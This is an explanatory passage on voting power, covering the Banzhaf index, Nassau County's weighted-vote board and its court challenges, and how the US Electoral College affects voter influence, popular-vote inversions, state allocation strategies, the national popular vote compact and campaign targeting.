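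A computer analyst then examined more than 2,000 combinations of votes and quotas. According to *Franklin v. Krause*, the 1973 appeal over the new plan, he gave the board's attorney 100 possibilities, and the attorney passed about half a dozen to the board. The supervisors, whose own power depended on the choice, settled on 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes, with a quota of 71.

For ordinary measures, this was exactly the same rule as before. Under both plans, a measure passed if it had the support of one of these groups:

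- both Hempstead supervisors and any other member
- one Hempstead supervisor, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead
- one Hempstead supervisor, Oyster Bay and both cities

No other combination was enough unless it contained one of these. Every member therefore had the same power as in 1962.

In *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, called the plan "a strained attempt to keep the old unconstitutional apportionment". Hempstead now had 70 votes, more than half the total but one short of the 71 it needed. The state's highest court nevertheless upheld the plan. It acknowledged rejecting the earlier plan over the same point, but said the law had since become more flexible for local governments. It also relied on the computer analysis, in which shares of voting power ranged from 3.5 percentage points below shares of population to 3.8 points above.

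After the 1980 census the board changed the votes again. This time the rule did change:

| | Share of population | Votes | Pivotal cases out of 32 | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two members) | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 15 + 13 | 53.8% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 11 | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 9 | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1 | 1.9% |

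An ordinary measure now needed 65 of 108 votes. Long Beach had one more vote than Glen Cove but three times the power, because the Hempstead supervisors had exactly 65 votes with Long Beach and only 64 with Glen Cove.

Neaher describes the dispute over how to measure a mismatch between voting power and population. The county subtracted Long Beach's share of the population from its share of the voting power and found an excess of only 3.2 percentage points. The plaintiffs divided that gap by the city's share of the population and got 124%. Subtraction makes almost any error look small when a place has few people. The appeals court held that it was bound by the US Supreme Court's dismissal of the earlier Nassau case, in which the county had used subtraction.

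Long Beach had 1.4 times as many people as Glen Cove, but no rule for six members could have given it 1.4 times the power without making both cities far too powerful. The reason is a fact about counting. Take any winning coalition that doesn't include a certain member. If he joins, it still wins. The coalitions that win only because of him are therefore the winning coalitions with him, minus the winning coalitions without him. If there are W winning coalitions and x of them include him, he is pivotal in

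x − (W − x) = 2x − W

cases. Since 2x is even, the members' counts are either all even or all odd. If Glen Cove is pivotal in one case, Long Beach can be pivotal in one or three, but not two. Counts of 5 and 7 would be close to the right ratio. But with six members the counts never add up to more than 60, the total when everyone has one vote and four are needed, so the two cities would have at least 20% of the power with 4.4% of the people.

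The same allocation of votes also applied to decisions that required a two-thirds majority, which the 1982 plan set at 72 votes. For those decisions, Oyster Bay had 22 votes and North Hempstead had 15, but each was pivotal in nine cases, so they had equal power.

### When two members always agree

Banzhaf power is calculated as if each supervisor voted independently and were equally likely to vote yes or no. In the lawsuit that ended the system, the plaintiffs objected that Hempstead's two supervisors almost always voted as a partisan bloc. They cited Banzhaf, who had remarked that Hempstead's power was not simply the sum of its two supervisors' power.

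If the Hempstead supervisors always voted together under the 1982 plan, they would have 58 votes. Nothing could pass without them, since the other four members had only 50 votes. With them, any measure would pass if Oyster Bay, North Hempstead or Long Beach also supported it. These three would have equal power despite their very different populations. The Hempstead bloc would be pivotal whenever at least one of the three supported the measure, which has probability 7/8, and each of the three would be pivotal with probability 1/8. That gives Hempstead 70% of the power and the three others 10% each.

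If the Hempstead supervisors always voted together, Glen Cove would be a dummy, with no voting power, even though a computer had checked the plan to make sure every member had some. Glen Cove's vote is pivotal only when the Hempstead supervisors disagree and the presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach vote with it.

*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) extends Banzhaf power to teams whose members follow a leader only some of the time. In Nassau, for example, if the Hempstead supervisors agreed 90% of the time and the other members still tossed coins, Glen Cove's vote would be decisive once in 160 decisions instead of once in 32.

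One reply is that a constitution shouldn't be designed around alliances. Parties and friendships change, while the number of votes each member has stays fixed until the next census. If the weights were corrected for today's alliances, members would gain or lose votes because of their opinions. Fuld had likewise distinguished the power of a vote from the influence of the person who casts it. Nassau's lawyers argued that how a supervisor voted was irrelevant to whether he had the right number of votes.

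This is a good reason not to build party loyalties into a voting rule, but it is less convincing for the two Hempstead supervisors. The same voters elected both of them, so their tendency to agree came partly from the design of the board. Counting Hempstead as a single member would not have solved the problem, though, because a member who represents 56% of the population either decides everything alone or can lose to members who represent a minority.

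### The end of Nassau's system

The US Supreme Court also had doubts about the Banzhaf index. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), it called the approach theoretical because it left out party, race and past voting. It returned to the question in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989), a case about a New York City board. Three citywide officials had two votes each on the board, and the five borough presidents had one each, even though Brooklyn had about six times as many people as Staten Island.

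The city defended this board with a Banzhaf calculation that combined each official's chance of being pivotal on the board with a citizen's chance of being pivotal in that official's election. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the method and compared the number of people per representative instead. Justice White wrote that determining whether districts actually had equal power over a legislature's decisions would be a difficult and constantly changing task, and that a calculation that ignored the legislature's day-to-day work hardly accomplished it.

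Four years later, in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, federal trial judge Spatt (1993) applied this reasoning to Nassau and declared the board unconstitutional. The county had argued that *Morris* was different because the city hadn't weighted its officials' votes by population. It also said it used the index only to assign votes, not to measure how far the result departed from equality. Spatt found the distinction artificial.

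His own calculation is open to criticism because it treats all six supervisors as if they had one vote each. He divided the county's population by six and compared the result with the number of people each supervisor represented, which gave a total deviation of 156%. Any board with very unequal districts fails that test, however carefully the county chooses the weights. The plaintiffs' figures on power were better evidence against the plan. Their expert put the total deviation in voting power relative to population at 136%.

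The Nassau County Legislature, which replaced the board, first met on January 1, 1996. Its 19 members come from separate districts and have one vote each, so the county now has to draw district lines instead of searching for voting weights.

Spatt's order applied only to Nassau, and weighted votes remained in use elsewhere in the state. The Cattaraugus County legislature, for example, adopted weighted voting as an interim measure in April 2003, according to *Wright v County of Cattaraugus*. The month before, voters had rejected a plan for a smaller legislature with new districts.

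## The US Electoral College: how much one voter's ballot counts

A US presidential election is a weighted vote, like those of the Nassau board, but among 51 blocs instead of six people, and the voters in each bloc decide how to cast its votes. Each state has one electoral vote for each of its seats in the House of Representatives and two for its senators. Washington, D.C., has three. The total is 435 + 100 + 3 = 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. House seats are allocated by population, but every state has at least one, so no state has fewer than three electoral votes. In the 2024 and 2028 elections, California has 54, Texas has 40, and six states have three.

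All states except Maine and Nebraska give all their electoral votes to the candidate who comes first in the state. Maine and Nebraska give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. With two candidates, this two-tier rule is strategy-proof for the same reason as the three-district rule, but it is not equitable, because the states differ in size.

Since the number of electoral votes, 538, is even, two candidates can tie at 269 each. The House then chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. Miller (2009), in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College*, puts the chance of a tie at about 0.8% if every voter chooses by coin toss.

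### Pivotal in the state and in the country

A voter changes the national result only if his vote changes the result in his state and his state's bloc changes the result in the country. When everybody else tosses a coin, these two events are independent, because one depends on votes inside the state and the other on votes elsewhere. So:

voter's power = (chance that he is pivotal in his state) × (chance that his state is pivotal)

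The second factor is the state's own Banzhaf power, because coin-tossing voters make every other state equally likely to back either candidate. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, point out that multiplying Banzhaf powers in this way can give the wrong answer when a tier doesn't treat the two sides alike. For example, if one candidate needed 60% of the vote to carry any state, she would almost never win one with coin-tossing voters, so the other states would no longer be equally likely to back either candidate.

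In a state with n voters, the first factor is about √(2/(πn)), as in the equal districts above. The second is roughly proportional to the state's number of electoral votes, e, because the state is pivotal when the other states give a candidate between 270 − e and 269 votes. These e possible totals are all near the middle of the distribution and about equally likely. A voter's power is therefore roughly proportional to e/√n.

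If electoral votes were proportional to population, a state four times as large would have four times the electoral votes, and each of its voters would have half the chance of being pivotal within it. Each voter would thus have 4 × 1/2 = 2 times the power. The two votes for senators reduce this advantage. A state with h House seats has h + 2 electoral votes, and if its population is proportional to h, its voters' power is proportional to (h + 2)/√h. Moving to a state four times as large multiplies a voter's power by (2h + 1)/(h + 2):

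| House seats | Electoral votes | Power of a voter in the larger state, compared with the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 8 | 4 and 10 | 1.25 |
| 5 and 20 | 7 and 22 | 1.57 |
| 10 and 40 | 12 and 42 | 1.75 |

The bonus cancels the advantage for the smallest states but matters little for large ones. The expression (h + 2)/√h is lowest at h = 2, so a voter has the least power in a state with enough people for about two House seats. Using the 2000 census, Miller likewise finds that if House seats could be fractional, voters in Idaho, which has two seats, would have the least power.

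### Banzhaf's ratio of 3.312 to 1

The first published calculation of this kind surprised people who thought that the system favoured small states. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, used the 1960 census and set the power of the weakest voters at 1:

| | Population in 1960 | Electoral votes | Relative power of a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16,782,304 | 43 | 3.312 |
| California | 15,717,204 | 40 | 3.162 |
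| Alaska | 226,167 | 3 | 1.838 |
| Missouri | 4,319,813 | 12 | 1.710 |
| Maine | 969,265 | 4 | 1.186 |
| Washington, D.C. | 763,956 | 3 | 1.000 |

New York had 3.9 times as many people as Missouri, and each of its voters had 1.94 times the power of a Missouri voter. The formula e/√n gives 1.82. The true ratio is higher because the largest blocs have slightly more power than their share of electoral votes. New York had 74 times as many people as Alaska, so a New York voter had about a ninth of an Alaskan's chance of deciding the result in their own state. But New York had 43 electoral votes and Alaska had three, which more than made up for the lower chance.

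The ratio in the title compares New York with Washington, D.C. Randolph and colleagues mistakenly name California instead of New York. Miller names the right pair but gives New York's advantage over Maine, the weakest state, as 2.973, when it is 2.79 by Banzhaf's own figures.

The constitutional amendment that gave Washington, D.C., electoral votes in 1961 doesn't allow it more than the least populous state has. In Banzhaf's table, Washington had three votes, while six states with fewer people had four. Part of the famous ratio therefore comes from a limit that applies only to Washington.

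### The current allocation

The pattern has hardly changed since 1960, although population has moved. Using the 2000 census, Miller found that a voter in California had about three times the power of a voter in Montana, then the largest state with three electoral votes. Without the two electoral votes each state gets for its senators, the ratio would have been about ten. Miller also found that a direct national vote would give everybody outside California more power than the Electoral College does, and 1.35 times as much on average. Voters lose power in any two-tier system, as they did with equal districts.

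In *Weighted Simple Games and the Topology of Simplicial Complexes*, Brooks, Šarčević and Volić (2022) calculated each state's power under the current allocation of electoral votes. California has 11.36% of the total power with 10.0% of the electoral votes, and the smallest states have 0.55% each. Combined with 2020 census populations, these figures make a Californian about 3.3 times as powerful as a voter in Idaho, where voters again have the least power.

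These calculations treat Idaho and Pennsylvania as equally likely to go either way. Brooks and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which 18 reliably Democratic states (counting Washington, D.C.) vote as one bloc with 214 electoral votes and 21 reliably Republican states vote as another with 166. The two blocs never join the same side, and the other twelve states can join either. In this model, Florida has 11.7% of the power and Pennsylvania 7.5%, while the Democratic bloc has 30.9% and the Republican bloc 6.9%.

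Neither party can reach 270 in this model without its own bloc, so a bloc counts as critical whenever its party wins. Its score reflects how often that happens if coin tosses decide the free states, which is about 81% of the time for the Democrats and 18% for the Republicans. These scores therefore don't measure influence in the usual sense. An individual voter in a safe state has no power here, because the model fixes the state's choice in advance.

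The results also depend on which states count as safe. Brooks and colleagues put Nevada in the Democratic bloc and treated Florida, Ohio and Iowa as open. Two years later, in *The state of play in the 7 states that will decide the election*, the forecaster Nate Silver (2024) listed seven battleground states, including Nevada but not Florida, Ohio or Iowa. He wrote that knowing the winners of those seven would identify the national winner about 99% of the time.

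Suppose that the rest of the country votes as it did in 2024, which gives the Democrats 226 electoral votes and the Republicans 219, and that Silver's seven states toss coins. Counting a 269–269 tie as half a win for each side, their chances of being pivotal are:

| State | Electoral votes | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 46% |
| Georgia | 16 | 34% |
| North Carolina | 16 | 34% |
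| Michigan | 15 | 30% |
| Arizona | 11 | 23% |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 21% |
| Nevada | 6 | 12% |

### Real margins don't shrink like coin tosses

All of the calculations for individual voters still assume that voters within each state choose by coin toss. If 7 million people voted this way, each candidate's share would typically be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 50%, and a result of 51% to 49% would practically never happen.

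Banzhaf's conclusion that voters in large states have an advantage depends on elections there being closer. A voter in a state four times as large has half the chance of breaking a tie, instead of a quarter, only if the percentage margins there are typically half as wide. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this with every state's results in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the typical percentage margin is proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters. α would be −0.5 if votes were coin tosses and 0 if margins didn't depend on size. The best fit was −0.16. Larger states did have slightly closer elections, but the difference was far too small to support Banzhaf's conclusion.

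They found the same in US state legislatures, in both houses of Congress and in European national elections. In each case the best-fitting exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and they suggest −0.1 as a rough overall figure.

Voters don't decide independently. A recession or a scandal moves millions of them in the same direction, and other swings affect a single region or state. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its results would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but they vary more than that.

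To confirm this explanation, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi removed the swings from the data. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted all districts in each year by the same amount so that the country split evenly, and then assigned the districts to states at random. In these artificial states the best exponent was −0.494, very close to the −0.5 that coin tosses imply. The square-root formula is therefore correct when states are made up of independent groups of voters, which isn't true of real states.

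The exponent determines which states come out ahead. If typical margins are proportional to n^α, the chance that one vote breaks a tie is proportional to 1/n^(1+α). Taking a state's chance of being pivotal as proportional to its electoral votes, a voter in Wyoming compares with one in California as follows:

| Exponent α | Chance of breaking a tie in the state | Power of a voter in Wyoming, compared with California |
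|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (coin tosses) | proportional to 1/n^0.5 | 0.46 |
| −0.16 (presidential elections) | proportional to 1/n^0.84 | 1.9 |
| −0.1 (rough overall figure) | proportional to 1/n^0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 (no effect of size) | proportional to 1/n | 3.8 |

In the last row, power is electoral votes per person. Banzhaf used the same measure for a proposal to split each state's electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote, under which Alaskans would have had more than five times the power of Californians.

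The table compares two extreme states, and most of the others have similar numbers of electoral votes per person. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi report a separate analysis, based on election forecasts for 1952 to 1992, that found hardly any relation between a state's size and the chance that one of its votes would decide the election. Voters in the very smallest states had a slightly higher chance than the rest.

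Banzhaf had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that he was measuring the power created by the rules and the distribution of population, not anyone's influence on a particular election. As with the Nassau board, there is a case for ignoring current loyalties when setting the rules. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is reliably Republican. Dennis Leech, another defender of power indices, argues that every combination of votes should get equal weight because every voter is free to choose.

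Gelman, Katz and Bafumi accept that a measure of the rules should ignore passing party loyalties, but they reply that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow neighbours to be swayed by the same events. It then matters how strongly they are swayed, and the evidence on that comes from many decades and several countries. This reply is convincing because the weak link between an electorate's size and the closeness of its elections isn't specific to Utah or New York today. Even a designer who knows nothing about future parties therefore has no good reason to assume the strong link that coin tosses imply. The coin-toss calculation correctly describes the rule under one simple assumption, but it is poor evidence that the Electoral College favours large states in practice.

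### The chance that one vote decides

A voter's influence in a given year depends heavily on the state's political loyalties, so forecasters estimate it from a range of likely results. Suppose that 7 million people will vote in a state and that the forecast is an even split, with a standard error of two percentage points. The probability density at exactly 50% is then 1/(0.02 × √(2π)), or about 20, and dividing it by 7 million gives a chance of roughly 1 in 350,000 that a single vote decides the state. If every voter chose by coin toss, the chance would be about 1 in 3,300. If the winner needs the state in a third of the cases in which it ties, the forecast gives a single vote about a 1 in a million chance of deciding the presidency.

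The two factors are no longer independent. If the country is close enough for Utah's six votes to matter, Utah will almost certainly vote Republican by a wide margin. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of a tie in the state given that the winner needs its votes.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi show that recounts and court rulings, like those in Florida in 2000, barely change the chance that one vote affects the outcome. This answers the common objection that no single vote ever settles a large election because recounts and courts decide the close ones. Suppose that any margin of up to 1,000 votes in either direction leads to a dispute, and that within this range each extra vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by 1 in 2,000. One vote then has a much smaller effect than it would in an exact tie, but the election is about 2,000 times as likely to land in the disputed range as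 to end in an exact tie, so the two changes cancel out.

A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where it was highest. Gelman (2008), in a short summary with the same title, put the average for the whole country at 1 in 60 million. For the closer election of 2016, Gelman (2016) used a poll-based model by Pierre-Antoine Kremp:

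| States in 2016 | Chance that one vote decides the presidency |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 1 million |
| Nevada, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 1 in 2 million |
| Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina, Florida | 1 in 3 million |
| Maine | 1 in 5 million |
| The safest states | 1 in a billion or less |

Published estimates for Pennsylvania in 2024 ranged from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 3 million. Estimates often differ this much because they depend heavily on how much uncertainty the forecaster allows. Gelman considers figures near 1 in a million fairly solid, since one can check them by counting the realistic results in a close state, but he calls figures near 1 in a billion speculative.

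In 2016, a vote in New Hampshire was about a thousand times as likely to matter as one in the safest states. Banzhaf's largest ratio was 3.3. In a given year, a state's size affects a voter's influence much less than how close the race there is.

That influence doesn't last, however. None of the four states at the top of the 2008 list was among Silver's seven battlegrounds in 2024. The estimates can't show whether the allocation of electoral votes is fair, because a state can gain or lose nearly all of this influence without any change in the rule. They can still help a citizen decide whether to vote or a campaign decide where to advertise.

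### When the popular vote and the Electoral College disagree

With nine voters in three districts, inversions occurred in about a tenth of all vote patterns. Four US presidents have won the Electoral College with fewer popular votes than their main opponent since 1836, by which time nearly every state let its citizens vote for president:

| Election | President | Winner of the popular vote | Popular-vote margin |
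|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Hayes | Tilden | 3.0 points |
| 1888 | Harrison | Cleveland | 0.8 points |
| 2000 | Bush | Gore | 0.5 points |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | 2.1 points |

Kennedy's victory in 1960 may be a fifth case, depending on how one counts the popular vote in Alabama, where some Democratic electors had not pledged to support him. In 1824 Andrew Jackson led the popular vote and lost, but nobody had a majority of the electoral votes and the House chose John Quincy Adams.

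Four or five cases are too few to show how likely inversions are. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, therefore estimated how state results vary from one election to the next and simulated elections that could have happened. In their models a party's vote share in a state has up to four parts:

state result = usual result + national swing + swing shared by similar states + local swing

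Similar states are those that resemble each other in region, education or racial composition. The models differ in which swings they include and how large those swings can be, and some draw on past results instead of assuming a particular distribution. For each model, Geruso and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections and compared the popular vote with the Electoral College. They did this separately for several periods because the parties' strongholds have changed so much.

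In elections decided by less than one percentage point, their basic model gives these probabilities of an inversion:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1836–1852 | 39% |
| 1872–1888 | 44% |
| 1988–2016 | 42% |

In 109 versions of the model for the modern period, the figure was never below 40%, even with the elections of 2000 and 2016 left out. Of the six actual elections since 1836 with margins this small, two were inversions, or three if 1960 is counted.

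When the popular vote is practically tied, a handful of votes determines who leads it but almost never affects the Electoral College, so the leader is as likely to lose the election as to win it, averaged over the two parties. The simulations show that this risk falls slowly as the margin grows. In the basic model for 1988 to 2016, the popular-vote leader still loses 35% of all elections with a margin within two points, and a Democrat who leads by three points, or about 4 million votes at 2016 turnout, loses 15% of the time.

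Inversions are much rarer across all elections than in close ones. In a model based on the elections from 1964 to 2016, the overall rate is 5.9%, compared with about 21% when voters toss coins in many large, equal districts. The coin-toss rate is higher because nearly every election in that model is close, which real elections often aren't.

The party that benefits has changed over time. In the basic model for 1988 to 2016, a Republican who narrowly loses the popular vote still wins the presidency 65% of the time. From 1872 to 1888, Democrats had the advantage. Southern states received electoral votes for all their Black residents but prevented many of them from voting, so Democrats needed fewer popular votes there for each electoral vote.

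The two electoral votes each state gets for its senators mainly affect which party benefits from inversions, although many people blame them for the inversions themselves. When Geruso and colleagues removed these votes from their simulations of modern elections, the Republican advantage shrank, but the probability of an inversion when the popular vote was within one point fell only from 42.4% to 41.6%.

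A simple measure of a party's Electoral College advantage in one election is the gap between its margin in the tipping-point state and its national margin. The tipping-point state is the one that brings the winner's total to 270 electoral votes when the winner's states are added in order from the widest margin to the narrowest. In 2016 it was Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.8 points while losing the national vote by 2.1, a gap of 2.9 points in his favour. In 2020 it was Wisconsin again, and the gap in Trump's favour was about 3.8 points. In 2024 it was Pennsylvania, which Trump won by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 nationally, so the Republican advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

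The tipping-point state is not necessarily pivotal. According to Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state*, it decided the outcome on its own in only seven of the 39 elections from 1868 to 2020. In 2024, no single state could have changed the result. Trump won 312 electoral votes. He would have had 293 without Pennsylvania, and even losing Texas would have left him with 272.

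## The US Electoral College: strategic moves by states, campaigns and voters

With two candidates, no citizen can gain by voting for the one they like less. But states and campaigns can still act strategically, because state legislatures decide how citizens' votes are converted into electoral votes and campaigns decide which voters to court. A third candidate also gives some voters a reason to abandon their favourite. Small counting errors are more likely to change the winner than in a single national vote.

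### Why nearly every state gives the winner everything

The Constitution lets each state's legislature choose how to appoint its electors, and the methods varied in the early elections. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Monroe that choosing electors by district would be best if every state did it, but it was folly for a few states to do so while the others voted as blocs. Virginia, their home state, switched to winner-take-all that year, and by 1832 almost every state used it.

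Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, prove that Jefferson's reasoning holds very generally. Suppose a majority of a state's voters prefer A, and the state wants to satisfy as many of its voters as possible. Each further electoral vote it gives to A makes A's victory more likely or changes nothing, whatever the other states do, so the state should give A all of them. Yet if no state has half of the electoral votes, some other combination of methods of allocating electoral votes would make every state better off. Winner-take-all ignores margins, so a state that splits 51–49 counts for as much as one of the same size that splits 80–20.

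An example with three equal states shows the dilemma. Each state splits either 55–45 or 80–20, in favour of either A or B. The four cases are equally likely and independent across states. A state's benefit is the percentage of its voters who like the national result minus the percentage who don't, so a state that splits 80–20 gets 60 if its majority's choice wins and −60 if it loses.

| Methods used | Average benefit of a winner-take-all state | Average benefit of a proportional state |
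|---|---|---|
| All three proportional | – | 20 |
| One winner-take-all, two proportional | 30.6 | 7.5 |
| Two winner-take-all, one proportional | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| All three winner-take-all | 17.5 | – |

If all three states use winner-take-all, a state's favourite wins unless both other states oppose it, which happens with probability 1/4. The average margin within a state is 35 points, so the average benefit is 35 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 17.5. Under proportional allocation, one 80–20 state can outweigh two 55–45 states, and the average benefit rises to 20.

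But that arrangement isn't stable. If one state returns to winner-take-all, its favourite loses only when both other states split 80–20 the other way, which has probability 1/16. Its benefit rises to 35 × (15/16 − 1/16) = 30.6, while the others' benefits fall to 7.5. A second state then does better by switching too, and the third neither gains nor loses by switching.

Switching from winner-take-all to proportional allocation does not always benefit every state. Kikuchi and Koriyama imagine a country of Florida and New York, with 29 electoral votes each, and Wyoming, with three. Under winner-take-all, any two states form a majority, so Wyoming has as much power as the others. Proportional allocation would cut Wyoming's expected benefit from 25 points to about 3. To make all three states better off, the two large ones would have to split their electoral votes more evenly than their voters split,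 so that each state's margin counts equally.

When there are many states, the interests of large and small states no longer conflict, at least if margins follow the same symmetric distribution everywhere. Kikuchi and Koriyama simulated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., with every possible margin equally likely, and found that all of them would gain if they switched to proportional allocation together. The expected benefit rose by about 17% in the smallest states and 11% in California.

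The simulation leaves out states' lasting party loyalties, which also make a state's leaders less willing to be the first to adopt proportional allocation. In 2024, proportional allocation in California alone would have given Donald Trump about 21 of the state's 54 electoral votes, while in Texas alone it would have given Kamala Harris about 17 of 40. Colorado's voters rejected proportional allocation in 2004, with only 34.1% in favor.

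### Maine and Nebraska

Maine has awarded some of its electoral votes by congressional district since 1972 and Nebraska since 1992. Nebraska has split its votes three times, in 2008, 2020 and 2024, when the Democratic candidate carried the district around Omaha. In Maine, Trump won the rural second district in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

If Harris had also won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2024, she would have had exactly 270 electoral votes, including one from Omaha. Without Omaha's vote, the result would have been a 269–269 tie, and the House would have chosen the president.

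Republicans therefore tried to change Nebraska's method before the election, and Trump lobbied state lawmakers himself. Maureen Terry, the majority leader of Maine's House, warned that Maine might respond by ending its own split, which would have cancelled the gain. Ordinary Maine laws take effect only 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so a late change in Nebraska would have left Maine no time to respond. The attempt failed when Mike McDonnell, a state senator who had left the Democrats for the Republicans, refused to support it (Salinas, 2026, *Nebraska Likely To See Another Winner-Take-All Debate, This Time For Constitutional Amendment*).

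Supporters tried again in April 2025. They needed 33 votes to end a filibuster and got 31, with 18 against. The Nebraska Legislature's *Electoral winner-take-all proposal stalls on first round* reports that Loren Lippincott, the bill's sponsor, argued that voting as a bloc would give Nebraska more influence. Merv Riepe replied that the contest for Omaha's vote brought attention and resources that the area wouldn't otherwise get. Senator Bob Andersen saw the attention as a drawback, and said that more than $5.5 million from outside the state came into the district during the presidential campaign.

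Lippincott's argument matches Kikuchi and Koriyama's model, in which only the winner matters to a state. Most Nebraskans vote Republican, so giving the Republican five electoral votes serves them better than giving four. Riepe's point about campaigning is outside the model. Trump won the state by about 20 points in 2024, so under winner-take-all neither party would have any reason to campaign there.

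In February 2026 a Republican senator gave priority to a constitutional amendment with the same aim. He told Salinas that he didn't expect it to pass. He said the governor's office had asked him to prioritize it because it believed that federal funding for Nebraska depended on a visible effort. The prospects have since worsened, as Republicans will hold only 30 seats in the next legislature (Dunker, 2026, *With no supermajority, Nebraska lawmakers eager to find compromise on big challenges*).

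### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

If no state wants to be the first to change how it allocates its electoral votes, states can agree to change together. Under the 2006 National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member promises to give all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when the members together have at least 270 electoral votes. Until then they keep their existing methods, so a state risks nothing by joining early. Once the compact is active, its members' electoral votes decide the election, however the other states allocate theirs.

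By November 2026, 18 states and Washington, D.C., had joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. They have 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for the compact to take effect. Democrats had just won control of the governorship and both legislative chambers in five more states, which have a combined 61 votes. If all five joined, the total would be 283, as Pantazi (2026) notes in *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*.

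If no other state joins or leaves, the five are in effect a committee with a quota of 48:

| State | Electoral votes | Needed to reach 270? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | yes |
| Michigan | 15 | yes |
| Arizona | 11 | any two of these three |
| Wisconsin | 10 | any two of these three |
| Nevada | 6 | any two of these three |

Pennsylvania and Michigan can each block the compact. Nevada has as much say as Arizona, with little more than half the votes.

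All five were among the seven battleground states of 2024, so they would lose their extra importance under the compact. Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed it in 2019 for this reason, and Michigan did not adopt it in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats last controlled its government. Legislators in all five states have introduced bills to join, but Pantazi doubts that joining will be a priority for the new majorities.

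The main legal dispute concerns the Constitution's Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with one another without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has long applied the clause only to agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Supporters say the compact does not do this, because the Constitution already lets each legislature decide how to appoint electors. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues that the Constitution still requires Congress to approve the compact.

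Members might also break their promise. In 2024 the compact would have required California to give its 54 votes to Trump, who won the national vote but lost the state by 20 points. To guard against this, the agreement provides that a member that withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term remains bound until the next president has been chosen. A state could still leave earlier, and if the members had 283 votes, the departure of any state with more than 13 would suspend the compact.

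A smaller group of states could also pool its electoral votes without waiting for 270 by giving them all to the candidate who wins the group's combined popular vote. This repeats the winner-take-all dilemma on a larger scale. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite work by de Mouzon and colleagues finding that members of such regional agreements gain at everyone else's expense. Total welfare falls unless about 64% of the states take part.

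### Where campaigns go

Campaigns can choose which voters to persuade, but they can't change the voting rule or alter anyone's ballot. A visit that sways a few voters changes who becomes president only if the state is almost tied and its electoral votes decide the national result. *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) models two candidates who divide their time between states to maximise their chances of winning. In the model, they go to the states where both conditions are most likely to hold at once.

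Suppose a visit raises a candidate's share of a state's vote by a tenth of a percentage point. If the forecast is an even split with a standard error of two points, the visit has about a 2% chance of changing who wins the state. If the forecast is 58–42 with the same standard error, the chance is about 3,000 times smaller.

The correlation between the visits the model predicts and the visits candidates made was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004. *The Electoral College* (Strömberg, 2024) compares later elections with 1976, when California and New York were close states and received 12% and 10% of all visits. In 2020 neither received any, and Florida and Pennsylvania received the most.

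Inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini coefficient, more than doubled between 1976 and 2020. The pandemic reduced travel in 2020, but inequality had been nearly as high in 2016. The model predicted the same level for 2024, with Pennsylvania as the most valuable state. In 2020, 204 of the 212 general-election campaign events took place in twelve states. Strömberg attributes the rise in inequality to better polling and to growing political differences between states, which let campaigns ignore more states. From 2012 to 2024, 41 states voted for the same party in every presidential election.

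Winner-take-all causes the inequality in campaign visits between states. The extra electoral votes of small states contribute almost nothing, since the inequality hardly changed when Strömberg made electoral votes proportional to the number of voters in his model. The district method used in Maine and Nebraska would not solve the problem, because candidates would concentrate on close districts instead of close states. It would also give whoever drew the district lines influence over presidential elections. Under a national popular vote, candidates would still prefer places with many persuadable voters, but those voters are spread much more evenly.

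Strömberg cites an estimate that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in heavily targeted states. There is also evidence that presidents favour these states in office. Studies of thousands of disaster declarations found a bias towards battleground states after 1988, when Congress gave presidents more freedom to declare disasters. The 2018 tariffs favoured industries in politically competitive areas. Ma and McLaren estimate from trade policy that the political process gives a voter outside the swing states 77% of the weight of a voter inside them.

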